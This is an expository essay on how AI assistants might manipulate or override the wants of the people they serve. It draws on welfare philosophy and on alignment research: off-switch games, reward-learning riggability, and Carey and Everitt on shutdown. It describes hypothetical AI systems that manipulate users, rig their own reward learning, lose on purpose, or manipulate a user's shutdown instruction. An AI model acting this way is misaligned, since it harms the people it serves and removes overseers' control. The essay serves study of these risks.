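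History gives some support to Byrnes's account. In the nineteenth century, many parents in Britain and the United States quietened their babies with syrups containing opium or morphine, which shops sold openly as remedies for teething and crying. Some of the babies died. These parents presumably loved their children as much as parents do now, but the syrups were respectable and few people knew how dangerous they were. Parents have since learned more about the danger, which is consistent with any account of parental love, but a norm against sedating children has also developed. If such norms account for much of parents' restraint, a machine with a parent's affection but none of a parent's norms might readily sedate those in its care. Explaining the restraint by norms is compatible with explaining it by love, since the norm may exist because people care about more than whether a child is calm.

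They have different implications for a designer, however. If Turner and Sotala are right, the task is to get a machine to care about people and what they want, and a separate drive to restrain its sympathy may be unnecessary. If Byrnes is right, the machine needs at least two drives in balance. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he argues both sides, as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist fears that a machine that wanted bliss and also wanted to respect social norms would slowly shift the norms until they permitted bliss. The optimist answers that a machine with enough foresight to do this would also notice what it was doing and object. He adds that very strong Sympathy Reward leads to forced bliss and very weak Sympathy Reward has no effect, so some range in between should make the machine kind without letting kindness override everything else. The pessimist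 agrees that such a range probably exists, but the optimist admits he doesn't know where it is.

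## Why it matters how a person comes to be satisfied

Most parents would refuse to give their child a drug that brought lifelong bliss, but that doesn't settle whether they would be right, since the child would grow up content and never complain. The same question arises for a patient whose care assistant has talked her out of wanting to walk. If she is now happy and glad of the change, anyone who objects has to explain what went wrong. They might claim that she is worse off than she seems, or that the assistant wronged her even if she is better off.

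Whether she is worse off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts the answers into three kinds. Hedonists think the best life is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theorists think it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them, and others, such as being deceived, are bad.

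On one version of hedonism, which Parfit calls preference-hedonism, an experience is better if the person prefers having it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so by this standard thinking in torment was the better experience for him. Desire theorists need not count every desire. If you hope that a sick stranger recovers, and he does but you never hear of it, your own life has hardly improved. Parfit therefore considers a theory that counts only desires about one's own life, including the desire not to be deceived.

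### Parfit's drug

Parfit asks his readers to imagine that he injects them with an addictive drug. From then on they wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if unfulfilled for an hour. This never happens, because he keeps them well supplied. Their lives otherwise go on as before.

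Parfit imagines a person who is injected with an addictive drug, then craves another dose every morning and always gets it. Neither the cravings nor the injections feel good or bad. One theory of well-being adds up a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones. If each morning's craving has a strength of 10, and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2 every day, the addict gains 8 a day, or 2,920 a year. The theory therefore implies that the first injection greatly benefited the addict, which Parfit finds implausible. Hedonists easily avoid this conclusion because they count only pleasure and pain. Objective-list theorists also avoid it, because no sensible list of what is good for a person includes daily injections.

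If desire theorists ignored every desire that a person would prefer not to have, their theory would imply that great pain isn't bad for people, because people in great pain would prefer not to have the desire for it to stop. Parfit thinks it better to count only "global" preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict would prefer not to be addicted, both before and after the injection, and satisfying any number of morning cravings can't outweigh that preference.

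The philosopher Chris Heathwood, who defends the theory that adds up all desires, doubts in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that Parfit's case of the addictive drug is possible. It is hard to imagine someone who wants a thing intensely, knows that it is happening, goes on wanting it, and gets no pleasure from it. Parfit connects pleasure with wanting an experience while one has it, so by his own account the injection ought to be pleasant. But then the drug is like morning coffee, and a friend who introduces you to coffee does you no harm. Heathwood adds that the word "addiction" suggests distress, which Parfit has excluded from the story. The remaining wish to be free of the drug might be like the aversion to innocent pleasures that a severe religious upbringing can leave behind.

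Heathwood's reply makes the sums look less absurd, but it also implies that an agent could benefit people by giving them cravings that it can easily satisfy. Parfit's global preferences offer some protection against this, as long as the agent doesn't change them. The addict in his story always regrets the addiction, but a more sophisticated drug would remove the regret too.

### Nozick's machine

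In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like by stimulating their brains while they float in a tank. They might choose two years of writing a great novel or making friends, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. While inside, they would think it was all real. Nozick thought most of us wouldn't plug in for life. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has long been in the tank is neither courageous nor cowardly. And many people want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made.

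Later, in 1989, Nozick described a life closer to ordinary manipulation. A man takes pride in his art, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it. His partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out, and feels as happy as he would if their admiration and love were real. Nozick observes that few of us would want such a life for our children.

Hedonists have to accept that the man's life goes as well for him as one with the same experiences in which his family loved him. They can try to explain away our reaction. Deceptions usually come to light and hurt people, so we may find it hard to believe in one that never will. Those who refuse the machine may also be attached to the life they already have. Nozick asks readers who would plug in whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only because they thought that only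 experience could matter. This is a fair warning against using a theory to settle the case meant to test it, though the first impulse could still be mistaken.

Desire theorists can say that the man wants his children's love, not just the belief that he has it, so his life is going badly in a way that he cares about. Objective-list theorists reach the same verdict for a different reason. Nozick sides with them. He thinks a connection with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters.

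Desire theory and Nozick's view lead to different conclusions when an agent can change what people want. Suppose the care assistant first persuades the patient not to care whether others tell her the truth, and then lies to her about her scans. The lies don't frustrate any desire she still has, so a desire theorist who judges by her present desires can object only to the persuasion. On Nozick's view, the lies are still bad for her. His view protects her more, but it requires somebody to decide what is good for her regardless of what she wants.

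### Elster's fox

In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (2016) uses the fable in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, to ask why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people adjust their wants to what they can get. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants sees no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because it is convinced that it can't have them. Elster calls wants shaped in this way adaptive preferences.

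Hedonists can answer that the fox has missed the pleasure of eating the grapes, and an objective list might include good food. Desire theorists can point out that he is wrong about the grapes, and count what he would want if he knew the facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt developed a test of this kind in an essay in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, eds., 1998). For him, we rationally criticise a preference when vivid reflection on the facts changes it, for example because it came from false beliefs, overlooked facts or the suggestions of teachers.

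But suppose the fox makes no mistake and has lost his taste for ripe grapes. Reflection may not bring it back. A desire theorist can still compare two lives, judging each by the wants the fox would have in it. He does better in the life with the grapes, because he would eat them with delight, whereas without them he is only mildly content. This answer depends on how content he is without the grapes, and a manipulator could make him more content.

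Elster has two objections to satisfying wants that have adapted to what people can get. If wants adapted without limit, a rule to satisfy them would give no guidance, because any action would satisfy them. And even a fox who had fully adapted to going without grapes would have been better off if someone had given him some. An agent that maximises satisfaction could still choose between giving the fox grapes and getting him to stop wanting them, by picking whichever takes less effort.

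Some adaptation is wise, however. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately try to bring their desires into line with the world, whereas the fox's wants change without his knowledge. If he realised that he thought the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on believing it. A patient who decides to accept life in a wheelchair is like the Stoic. If the assistant quietly wears down her hopes, she is more like the fox, except that someone else caused the change.

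### Worse off, or wronged

Heathwood describes another drug. An eccentric billionaire offers you a "Brand-New Life" in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you have no wish to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. If you accept, you can never see your present friends or family again. But a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life, and you will end up with far more of your desires fulfilled. Heathwood believes the new life would be better for you, but says he wouldn't choose it himself. He adds that refusing it doesn't seem irrational, though he leaves open why.

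Now suppose the billionaire slips you the pill without asking. If Heathwood is right, you are better off, so you can't complain that he has made your life worse. But most people would think you have a serious complaint, because he made a decision that was yours to make. A patient has a similar complaint if her surgeon operates after she has refused, even if the operation succeeds.

One can try to count this wrong as a loss of welfare. Parfit suggests that an objective list of what is bad for people might include being manipulated, betrayed, or deprived of liberty or dignity. But other goods can outweigh a bad on such a list, so a large enough benefit would make the manipulation good for you overall. Those who think the billionaire wronged you can deny that the size of the benefit settles whether he was allowed to manipulate you. A designer faces the same choice between lowering an agent's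 score for manipulation and forbidding it.

Other philosophers deny that the new life is better. They think it benefits people to satisfy the wants they have or were going to have anyway, but not to create new wants in order to satisfy them. John Rawls complained that theories which rank lives by overall satisfaction treat us as "bare persons", ready to give up any attachment for a more satisfying one. Some add that the more the pill changes your values, the less the contented person in the new city is you. These views have more trouble with ordinary growth. A child who learns to love music acquires a new want, and she seems better off for it. A defender can reply that she was already disposed to enjoy music and only had to discover it, but it's not always clear whether a teacher has uncovered a disposition or created one.

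### What counts as manipulation

If manipulation wrongs people, it matters what counts as manipulation. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) takes three accounts from a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle. On the trickery account, manipulators induce a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unsuitable desire or emotion. On the pressure account, they make things worse for people who don't do what they want. On the bypassing account, they get round people's capacity for rational deliberation. Some familiar kinds of influence count as manipulation on one account but not on another.

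| Case | Faulty mental state? | Pressure? | Bypasses reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A therapist uses repeated exposure to weaken an exaggerated fear of falling | No | No | Partly |
| A teacher says that atoms are tiny solar systems, and marks the class on it | Yes | Yes | No |
| An advertisement shows a glamorous couple in a car | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| A friend claims to love a scarf that he dislikes | Yes | No | No |

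Of these four people, the teacher is perhaps the one we would least want to call a manipulator, but she counts as one under two of the accounts. Anne Barnhill's version of the trickery account adds that the faulty state is typically not in the person's best interests. With that addition, the teacher no longer counts as a manipulator, and the friend with the scarf probably doesn't either. But the addition might also exclude a care assistant that lies to a patient for her own good, which is the case in dispute. A defender of the pressure account could say that everyone knows about the marks in advance, but would then need to explain why an open threat is different. The pressure account also doesn't cover lies.

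The bypassing account fits the advertisement best, but nobody has made very clear what counts as bypassing deliberation. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking seem to bypass it, but it isn't obvious that they manipulate anyone. Whether exposure therapy bypasses deliberation can depend on whether one includes the patient's decision to have it. The exposure acts on her fear without going through her reasoning, but she used her reasoning when she agreed to the treatment.

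Despite these difficulties, the accounts can distinguish the assistant's honest conversation with the patient from its frightening one, which a satisfaction score cannot do. Unlike the honest conversation, the frightening one makes her more afraid than the danger warrants and takes place when she is too tired to think clearly.

### Definitions for machines

Kenton and colleagues combine the three accounts. They call a language agent's message manipulative if a human registers it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, because the message bypassed the human's deliberation, induced a faulty mental state or put the human under pressure. They suggest judging benefit by the agent's objective function, the formula that its designers trained it to score well on. A false statement that doesn't benefit the agent is then a mistake rather than manipulation, and designers may find it easier to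 remove a reward for misleading people than to prevent every mistake.

The definition is deliberately broad. Kenton and colleagues concede that it may include moving stories and jokes that briefly mislead the listener, but they would rather identify every such case, then decide which to prevent. They also count white lies as deception, even when the listener benefits, because they think an AI system should usually be able to help people without lying. For an agent whose goal is someone's satisfaction, the requirement that the agent benefit excludes very little, since anything that pleases the person also raises the agent's score.

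Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation could use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system with an incentive to manipulate may not do so, and a system without one could manipulate someone by chance if it acts at random. They think covertness probably is necessary. They class influence that people know about as persuasion if those people meaningfully assent to it, and as coercion if they don't. If a patient sees through the assistant's attempt to make her feel guilty but gives in anyway, Carroll and colleagues would call this coercion, while Kenton and colleagues would call it manipulation. Covertness is also hard to measure. A user may know that a program chooses her videos without knowing how it chooses, and asking her whether it has changed her may prompt her to say yes.

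Judging whether a system has harmed people requires a comparison. If one compares them with how they were before, every change looks harmful, including what they learn from the news. One could instead compare them with how they would have changed without the system, but it is unclear whether that means using a rival product or no product at all, and people left to themselves may become more polarised. Influence can also be mildly covert and still do good. For example, when a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more end up on the register, largely because changing a default takes effort.

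Intent is the most awkward of the four. With a person, we can ask what they were trying to do and check the answer against what they knew and wanted. Carroll and colleagues cite a formal test on which an agent intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and none of them was better according to its own model of the world and utility function. A trained language model has no separate model of the world or utility function that an investigator can read. Training may have made it more likely to produce flattering phrases because they earned good ratings, without the model ever planning to flatter.

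Leaving intent out also creates a problem. A system that is trying actions at random to see what earns reward might once do something covert, harmful and rewarding, and it seems odd to call such an accident manipulation. Instead of looking for intent, we could change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence, which would suggest something like planning. We could also set a weaker requirement. Marcia Baron, a moral philosopher, argues that even human manipulators need not realise that they are manipulating, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Kenton and colleagues drop intent altogether. American rules on manipulating financial markets require intent, while British rules do not. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making a system safe, whatever it intends.

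### Whose idea of welfare?

An agent that never manipulates anyone still has to decide what counts as helping. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a dilemma for anyone who wants to benefit others. If helpers go by their own theory of welfare, they will sometimes impose their will on the people they help. Carlsmith says he would be angry if someone gave him a luxury cruise for his own good when they could have raised the chance of a future utopia by 5%, even one he would never see. Suppose also that Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. A helper can give five units of pleasure to each or nine to Sally alone. A hedonist will give five to each, because that produces more pleasure in total, although both Sally and Bob would rather she had the nine.

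The alternative is to give people whatever they would want after ideal reflection on all the facts. This respects Sally and Bob, but it has consequences few people accept. If enough creatures in distant galaxies wanted paperclips above all else, we might have to build paperclip factories instead of relieving suffering here, even if the creatures would never find out. If enough sadists wanted someone to suffer in a patch of desert they would never visit, their combined preferences could outweigh the victim's. The helper could exclude the sadists, but would then be imposing a view about which preferences should count.

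Carlsmith dislikes both options but thinks that some imposition is the lesser evil. The dilemma is harder for people who assume, as he does when he sets it out, that there are no objective facts about what is good for someone, because they can't claim to be merely passing on the truth about welfare. To limit the imposition, he proposes that we don't press unwanted gifts on people and that we lean strongly towards what they want. For example, a grandmother who would prefer to give her grandson a guide to wildflowers should usually buy him the games console he wants.

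The grandmother could also work on the boy until he wants the wildflower guide. She would be giving him what he wants, and their conflict would seem to have vanished. But she would have imposed her will more thoroughly than if she had given him a book he didn't want, which he could at least have resented.

### When changing someone's wants helps them

Changing what a person wants may sometimes be good for them. Wants have no special authority just because someone already has them. Many come from habit, fear, fashion or a bad childhood, and plenty of people would gladly be rid of some of theirs. Heathwood gives the example of someone who has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if he did. If we judged only by his actual desires, we would have to say that his usual, barely exciting meal is better for him. Some services exist to influence people. Carroll and colleagues mention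 software that orders maths exercises, which is useful only if it changes what students believe.

Defenders of such influence usually attach conditions to it. One is consent, as when a user asks a recommender system to get her more interested in mathematics. But consent to a change of values is unusual, because the person can't fully know what it will be like to have the new ones, and an agent can also coax people into agreeing. A second condition, transparency, helps guard against coaxing. If the influence still works after the agent has explained what it is doing and why, it probably doesn't depend on a trick. Exposure therapy usually passes this test, but frightening the patient when she is tired probably wouldn't. The test is imperfect, because people who know how a car advertisement works may still buy the car.

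Another condition is that the person later endorses the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users beforehand how they would like to spend their time, and ask them after a change whether they approve of it. This seems to respect people's own judgement, and it allows for changes they couldn't have appreciated in advance. However, a process that changes what someone wants can also change their opinion of the process, as with forced wireheading and the complacency pill, which guarantees that people will be glad they took it.

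Even without manipulation, a person may be satisfied with whichever option they choose. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would never regret either choice. If the absence of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. He suggests comparing the strength of the preferences instead. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, the play gives him the better evening. This works well enough when the gladness comes from the evenings themselves, but an agent that can make him glad of a choice can also make him very glad of it.

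The problem becomes worse if designers reward an agent for endorsement. Suppose an assistant discusses life in a wheelchair honestly with 100 patients, and a month later 80 of them are glad it did. If it instead spends weeks relentlessly persuading them, 95 are glad it did. An assistant that maximises endorsement will choose the persuasion, because the patients' approval has become another signal for it to influence, like the rating out of ten.

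Endorsement is better evidence when the agent has had less chance to shape it. The patient could say in advance what kinds of change she would welcome. Afterwards, once she knows everything the assistant did, she could discuss the result with someone who gains nothing from her approval. Parents, friends and advertisers had shaped her earlier wants for years, but the assistant had not chosen those wants to improve its score. Prior consent is of little use for small children, who have few settled wants, or for people with advanced dementia who never said what they would accept. Someone else has to judge which changes would be good for them, and may well be wrong.

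## Assistants that must infer what a person wants

Nobody can write down everything a patient wants, so a care assistant has to infer much of it from what she says and does. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine watches someone's behaviour, assumes they are pursuing some reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) more or less well, and estimates that function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with having a robot learn a person's reward function this way and then adopt it. First, a robot that sees someone head for the coffee machine every morning could end up wanting coffee itself. Second, someone making coffee efficiently teaches the robot little, because she doesn't stop to show it where she keeps the spare supplies.

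Their alternative is the assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same world, see each other's actions and receive the same reward at every step,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. θ stays the same throughout the game, so there is no question about which of the person's wants should count. The robot's goal is also the same from beginning to end, namely to get the human as much reward as possible, and it learns about θ because this helps.

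In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and makes any two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the human considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that θ is above 0.5, so it guesses 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that infers she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither has teaching or learning as a goal.

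### The case for an uncertain assistant

Russell, who helped devise the assistance game, made it the basis of a general proposal for AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. He argues that this uncertainty makes machines easier to control and more likely to defer to people.

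In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a human can switch a robot off, but the robot can disable the switch first. A robot that is certain of its objective can only lose by being stopped. But if the robot is trying to maximise the human's reward and is unsure what that reward is, it can treat the human's reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is bad.

Suppose the care assistant thinks a plan is 60% likely to be worth 10 to the patient and 40% likely to be worth −10. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the plan and leaves the switch alone, and the patient always judges correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she judges wrongly a fraction e of the time, the expected value falls to 6 − 10e, which is still better than going ahead as long as e is below 40%. In general, deferring is better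 than going ahead as long as the patient is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad.

By the same rule, once the assistant is 95% sure that its plan is good, it will defer only to a patient who is wrong less than 5% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too sure of what someone wants, and knows that they are irrational, has less incentive to let them switch it off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be of much use. An assistant that learns from a patient for years will become more certain and have less incentive to defer, which is harmless if what it has learned is true.

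### When coaxing an answer gains nothing

An assistant that learns from a patient's answers has no reason to influence them as long as her reward function is fixed and the assistant correctly models how its own actions distort the evidence.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the patient wants to walk again. Physiotherapy is worth 5 to her if she does, and wheelchair training is worth 9 if she would rather not try. Each is worth nothing if she wants the other. If the assistant asks a neutral question, she answers truthfully and it provides the one she wants, for an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8.

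It could also ask a leading question, to which she would reply that she doesn't care about walking whatever she really wants. By Bayes' rule,

P(want | answer) = P(answer | want, question) × P(want) / P(answer | question).

With the leading question, the first factor is 1 whether or not she wants to walk, so the denominator is also 1. The assistant's belief stays at 80%, and its best option is to give her physiotherapy, with an expected value of 0.8 × 5 = 4. It loses 1.8 by asking a question whose answer it can't learn from.

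An assistant that took her answers at face value would ask the leading question. It would then be certain that she didn't want to walk, and would expect 9 from the wheelchair training, which is more than 5.8. By her real wants, the result is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.

An assistant that reasons correctly cannot fool itself in this way because, whatever it plans to do, the average of the beliefs it might end up with equals its current belief. It can expect to learn something, but it can't expect to learn that the patient has convenient wants. This removes only one motive for manipulation, and only if the assistant reasons correctly and the patient's wants are fixed. If those wants can change, the assistant may gain by changing them, even if it understands the evidence perfectly.

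### A wrong model of the person

Some manipulation distorts the evidence of what a person wants without destroying it, and an agent that thinks it can undo the distortion has less reason to avoid manipulating. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example. An operator wants one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability. The agent first decides whether to manipulate him. He then states what he wants, and the agent picks an action. If the agent doesn't manipulate him, he reports the right number. If it does, it expects his answer to move up by one, with 2 wrapping round to 0, so it can reverse the shift to find out what he wants.

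| What the agent does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Manipulates and corrects his answer, with the right model | More than 2/3 |
| Leaves him alone and does as he asks | 2/3 |
| Shuts down | 0 |
| Manipulates and corrects his answer, with the wrong model | −2/3 |

The payoffs make successful manipulation better than leaving the operator alone, so an agent that trusts its model will manipulate him. But if manipulation actually moves his answers down by one, or doesn't move them at all, subtracting one gives the wrong action every time, and he would have been better off if the agent had shut down. The agent can't detect the mistake from his answer, because all three numbers were equally likely to begin with and remain so whichever way the manipulation shifts them.

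An agent that doubted its model of the person would be less likely to manipulate them. If successful manipulation yielded 0.8, the agent would have to be more than 91% sure that its model was right before manipulating was worth the risk. An assistance game makes the agent uncertain about θ, but not necessarily about how people behave when it manipulates them. Designers would have to create that second uncertainty by including enough alternative models of the person.

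Carey and Everitt also prove that an agent in an assistance game will shut down whenever it should if four conditions hold. The conditions are that the agent has learned exactly what the person wants, has full control over its own shutdown, and knows everything relevant that the person has observed, and that the person never asks it to shut down unnecessarily. Few real users and assistants would meet all four.

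Even an agent that knows what someone wants can leave that person with no control over it. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction about whether to shut down, then does the opposite of what he says. He gets what he wants, because the chatbot shuts down when he would prefer it to. But if he only wanted the chatbot to obey him, the same policy would score −1, while shutting down would score 0. A chatbot that obeyed him without manipulating him would serve him in both cases.

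They therefore suggest requiring an agent to obey requests to shut down, to make sure the person notices when a shutdown is needed, and to avoid becoming so indispensable that shutting it down does harm. They acknowledge that the last two requirements refer to the person's true utility, which the agent was supposed to be learning. An agent could also meet all three requirements and still manipulate people about other things. For instance, it could cure cancer while manipulating its users into giving it more computing power.

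### Overridden, or getting what she wanted

An assistant that could predict everything a patient would do in every situation still couldn't tell from those predictions what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function together with a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If the patient skips her exercises, she may want to rest and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to walk but be weak-willed. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

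Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific way of dealing with such problems, doesn't help here. One of the simplest explanations of the patient's behaviour is that she wants exactly what she does at each moment. Another is that she wants nothing and merely behaves this way, and a third is that she hates everything she does and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. A sensible account of her wants and biases is more complicated than any of these. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible account gives another account that is about as simple, fits her behaviour equally well, and implies that the assistant should do the opposite.

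The problem also affects attempts to detect manipulation. Advertisers' software may show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that they like the product. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can leave a person alone or override her reward function, by anything from propaganda to brain surgery, after which she acts as if she were maximising a new one. Three explanations fit her behaviour. She may be rational throughout and have always wanted the new things in these new circumstances. The agent may have overridden her judgement but, by coincidence, pushed her towards what she would have wanted in those circumstances anyway. Or her wants may be unchanged, and the agent has made her act against them. Most of us would choose the third, but her behaviour doesn't favour it over the other two.

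Even a small chance that a person's new wants reflect what she really wanted can give an assistant a reason to change her. Suppose that leaving the patient alone scores 6 by her original wants. The assistant could instead make her want a quieter life, which is easy to provide. That life would score 10 if it was what she really wanted in her new circumstances, and 5.7 by her original wants. If the assistant gives the first possibility a probability of only 10%, overriding her has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.7 = 6.13. This is more than 6, so the assistant will override her. Since it can choose which new wants to give her, it can search for a set that makes the expected value of changing her higher than that of leaving her alone.

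If the patient is irrational to begin with, the assistant can gain even without the doubt, by making her perfectly rational in pursuing what she wants, so that she never skips an exercise. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that a robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person, since a robot that best served her preferences would also take control away from her. Their definition of overriding doesn't prevent this. They propose that an agent overrides a reward function when it puts the person in a situation where her behaviour does badly by that function, compared with what the agent could have brought about. By this standard, an assistant that respectfully leaves an irrational patient as she is has also overridden her. They concede that their model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

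People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that engineers would have to build such assumptions into a machine. Examining how a person's mind reaches a decision might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. Either she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win and has worked out from his confidence that he has the better hand. Reading the procedure she follows might let us tell which, but only if we already knew which parts of it represented the cards, Bob and winning.

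### Steering what one learns

So far, the assistant has tried to find out something that is already true about the patient. An engineer might instead build an assistant whose objective is whatever the patient last told it. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for cases where an agent influences how people train or update its reward function, for example by writing its own version of an update that the manufacturer was supposed to send.

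Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it can steer what it learns. In their main example, a child doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will adopt whichever answer a parent gives. A child who adopts the banker's reward function gets 10, and one who adopts the doctor's gets 1, because banking is easier to succeed at. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. This is still true if asking her reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right, because the child gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. Yet asking the father would then have been better for both a future banker and a future doctor.

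They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world, which the agent cannot affect, determine the reward function. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed, and let μ be a possible world. Then

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can give it evidence about which world it is in, but the world determines how likely each reward function is to be correct. If the child's parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the agent learns the same fact whichever parent it asks.

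A weaker property is being *unriggable*, which means that the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever it does. A process without this property is riggable, like the one in which the child knows that the parents disagree. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, since the child has an even chance of either answer from either parent. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because the choice of parent still determines the child's career whenever the two disagree. An unriggable process can still go badly wrong if the agent can influence it. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black on the toss of a coin and is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a one-half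 chance, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

One experiment tested the career example on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The ordinary agent adopts the first answer it hears, and stays undecided between the two careers if it doesn't ask. A second agent pursues the career the mother would name if the agent went straight to her, whether or not it goes.

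| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to answer "banker", the ordinary agent wastes four moves going to hear it, because an answer counts only once the agent has heard it. When both parents would answer "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money, since staying undecided gives it half credit for banking. In the coin-flip case, it asks the father because he is nearer.

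### What the person would have said

The second agent in these tests shows how to repair such a process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on gains nothing by doing this, because its own message is no evidence of what the person would have written. In the same way, designers can convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. They pick a default policy π₀, and the agent uses the reward function that the original process would have learned if it had followed π₀:

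P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

As the agent learns about the world, it gets better at estimating what would have happened under the default. The care assistant could pursue what the patient would have said she wanted if asked a neutral question in her first week. If it later frightens her out of wanting to walk, that answer doesn't change.

This method relies on a good default policy. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct by definition, so their tests can't show whether she was the right person to ask. If the default policy were to ask a leading question, the assistant would pursue whatever the patient would have said in reply. If the default were that the patient never meets the assistant, she might not know that physiotherapy works six times in ten. The agent also needs a causal model good enough to work out what would have happened under the default, so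 it could again have the wrong model of the person.

Making a learning process unriggable also makes it less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The researchers leave open whether an almost unriggable process could be easier to specify and to correct later. A designer who isn't confident of getting the process right at the first attempt may reasonably accept some risk of manipulation to be able to fix it later.

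### Other people's assistants

The assistance game has one person and one robot. With more people, an assistant that serves its own person perfectly may gain by manipulating someone else. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describes a hypothetical pandemic in which two people each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines. The people want two types of vaccine in different proportions, and both assistants hear each person's stated preference. But one assistant can poison the other person before he states his, so that his assistant doesn't learn what to make. This counts as manipulation under Ward's broad definition, by which an agent has an incentive to manipulate if it gains by influencing what someone does and that person ends up worse off. Misleading the other person about the vaccines could serve the same purpose.

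Ward proposes to fix this by giving the assistants a "shared value prior", the assumption that all humans have similar reward functions. Each assistant can then learn about what its own person wants from what the other person says, but it loses this evidence if it silences the other person.

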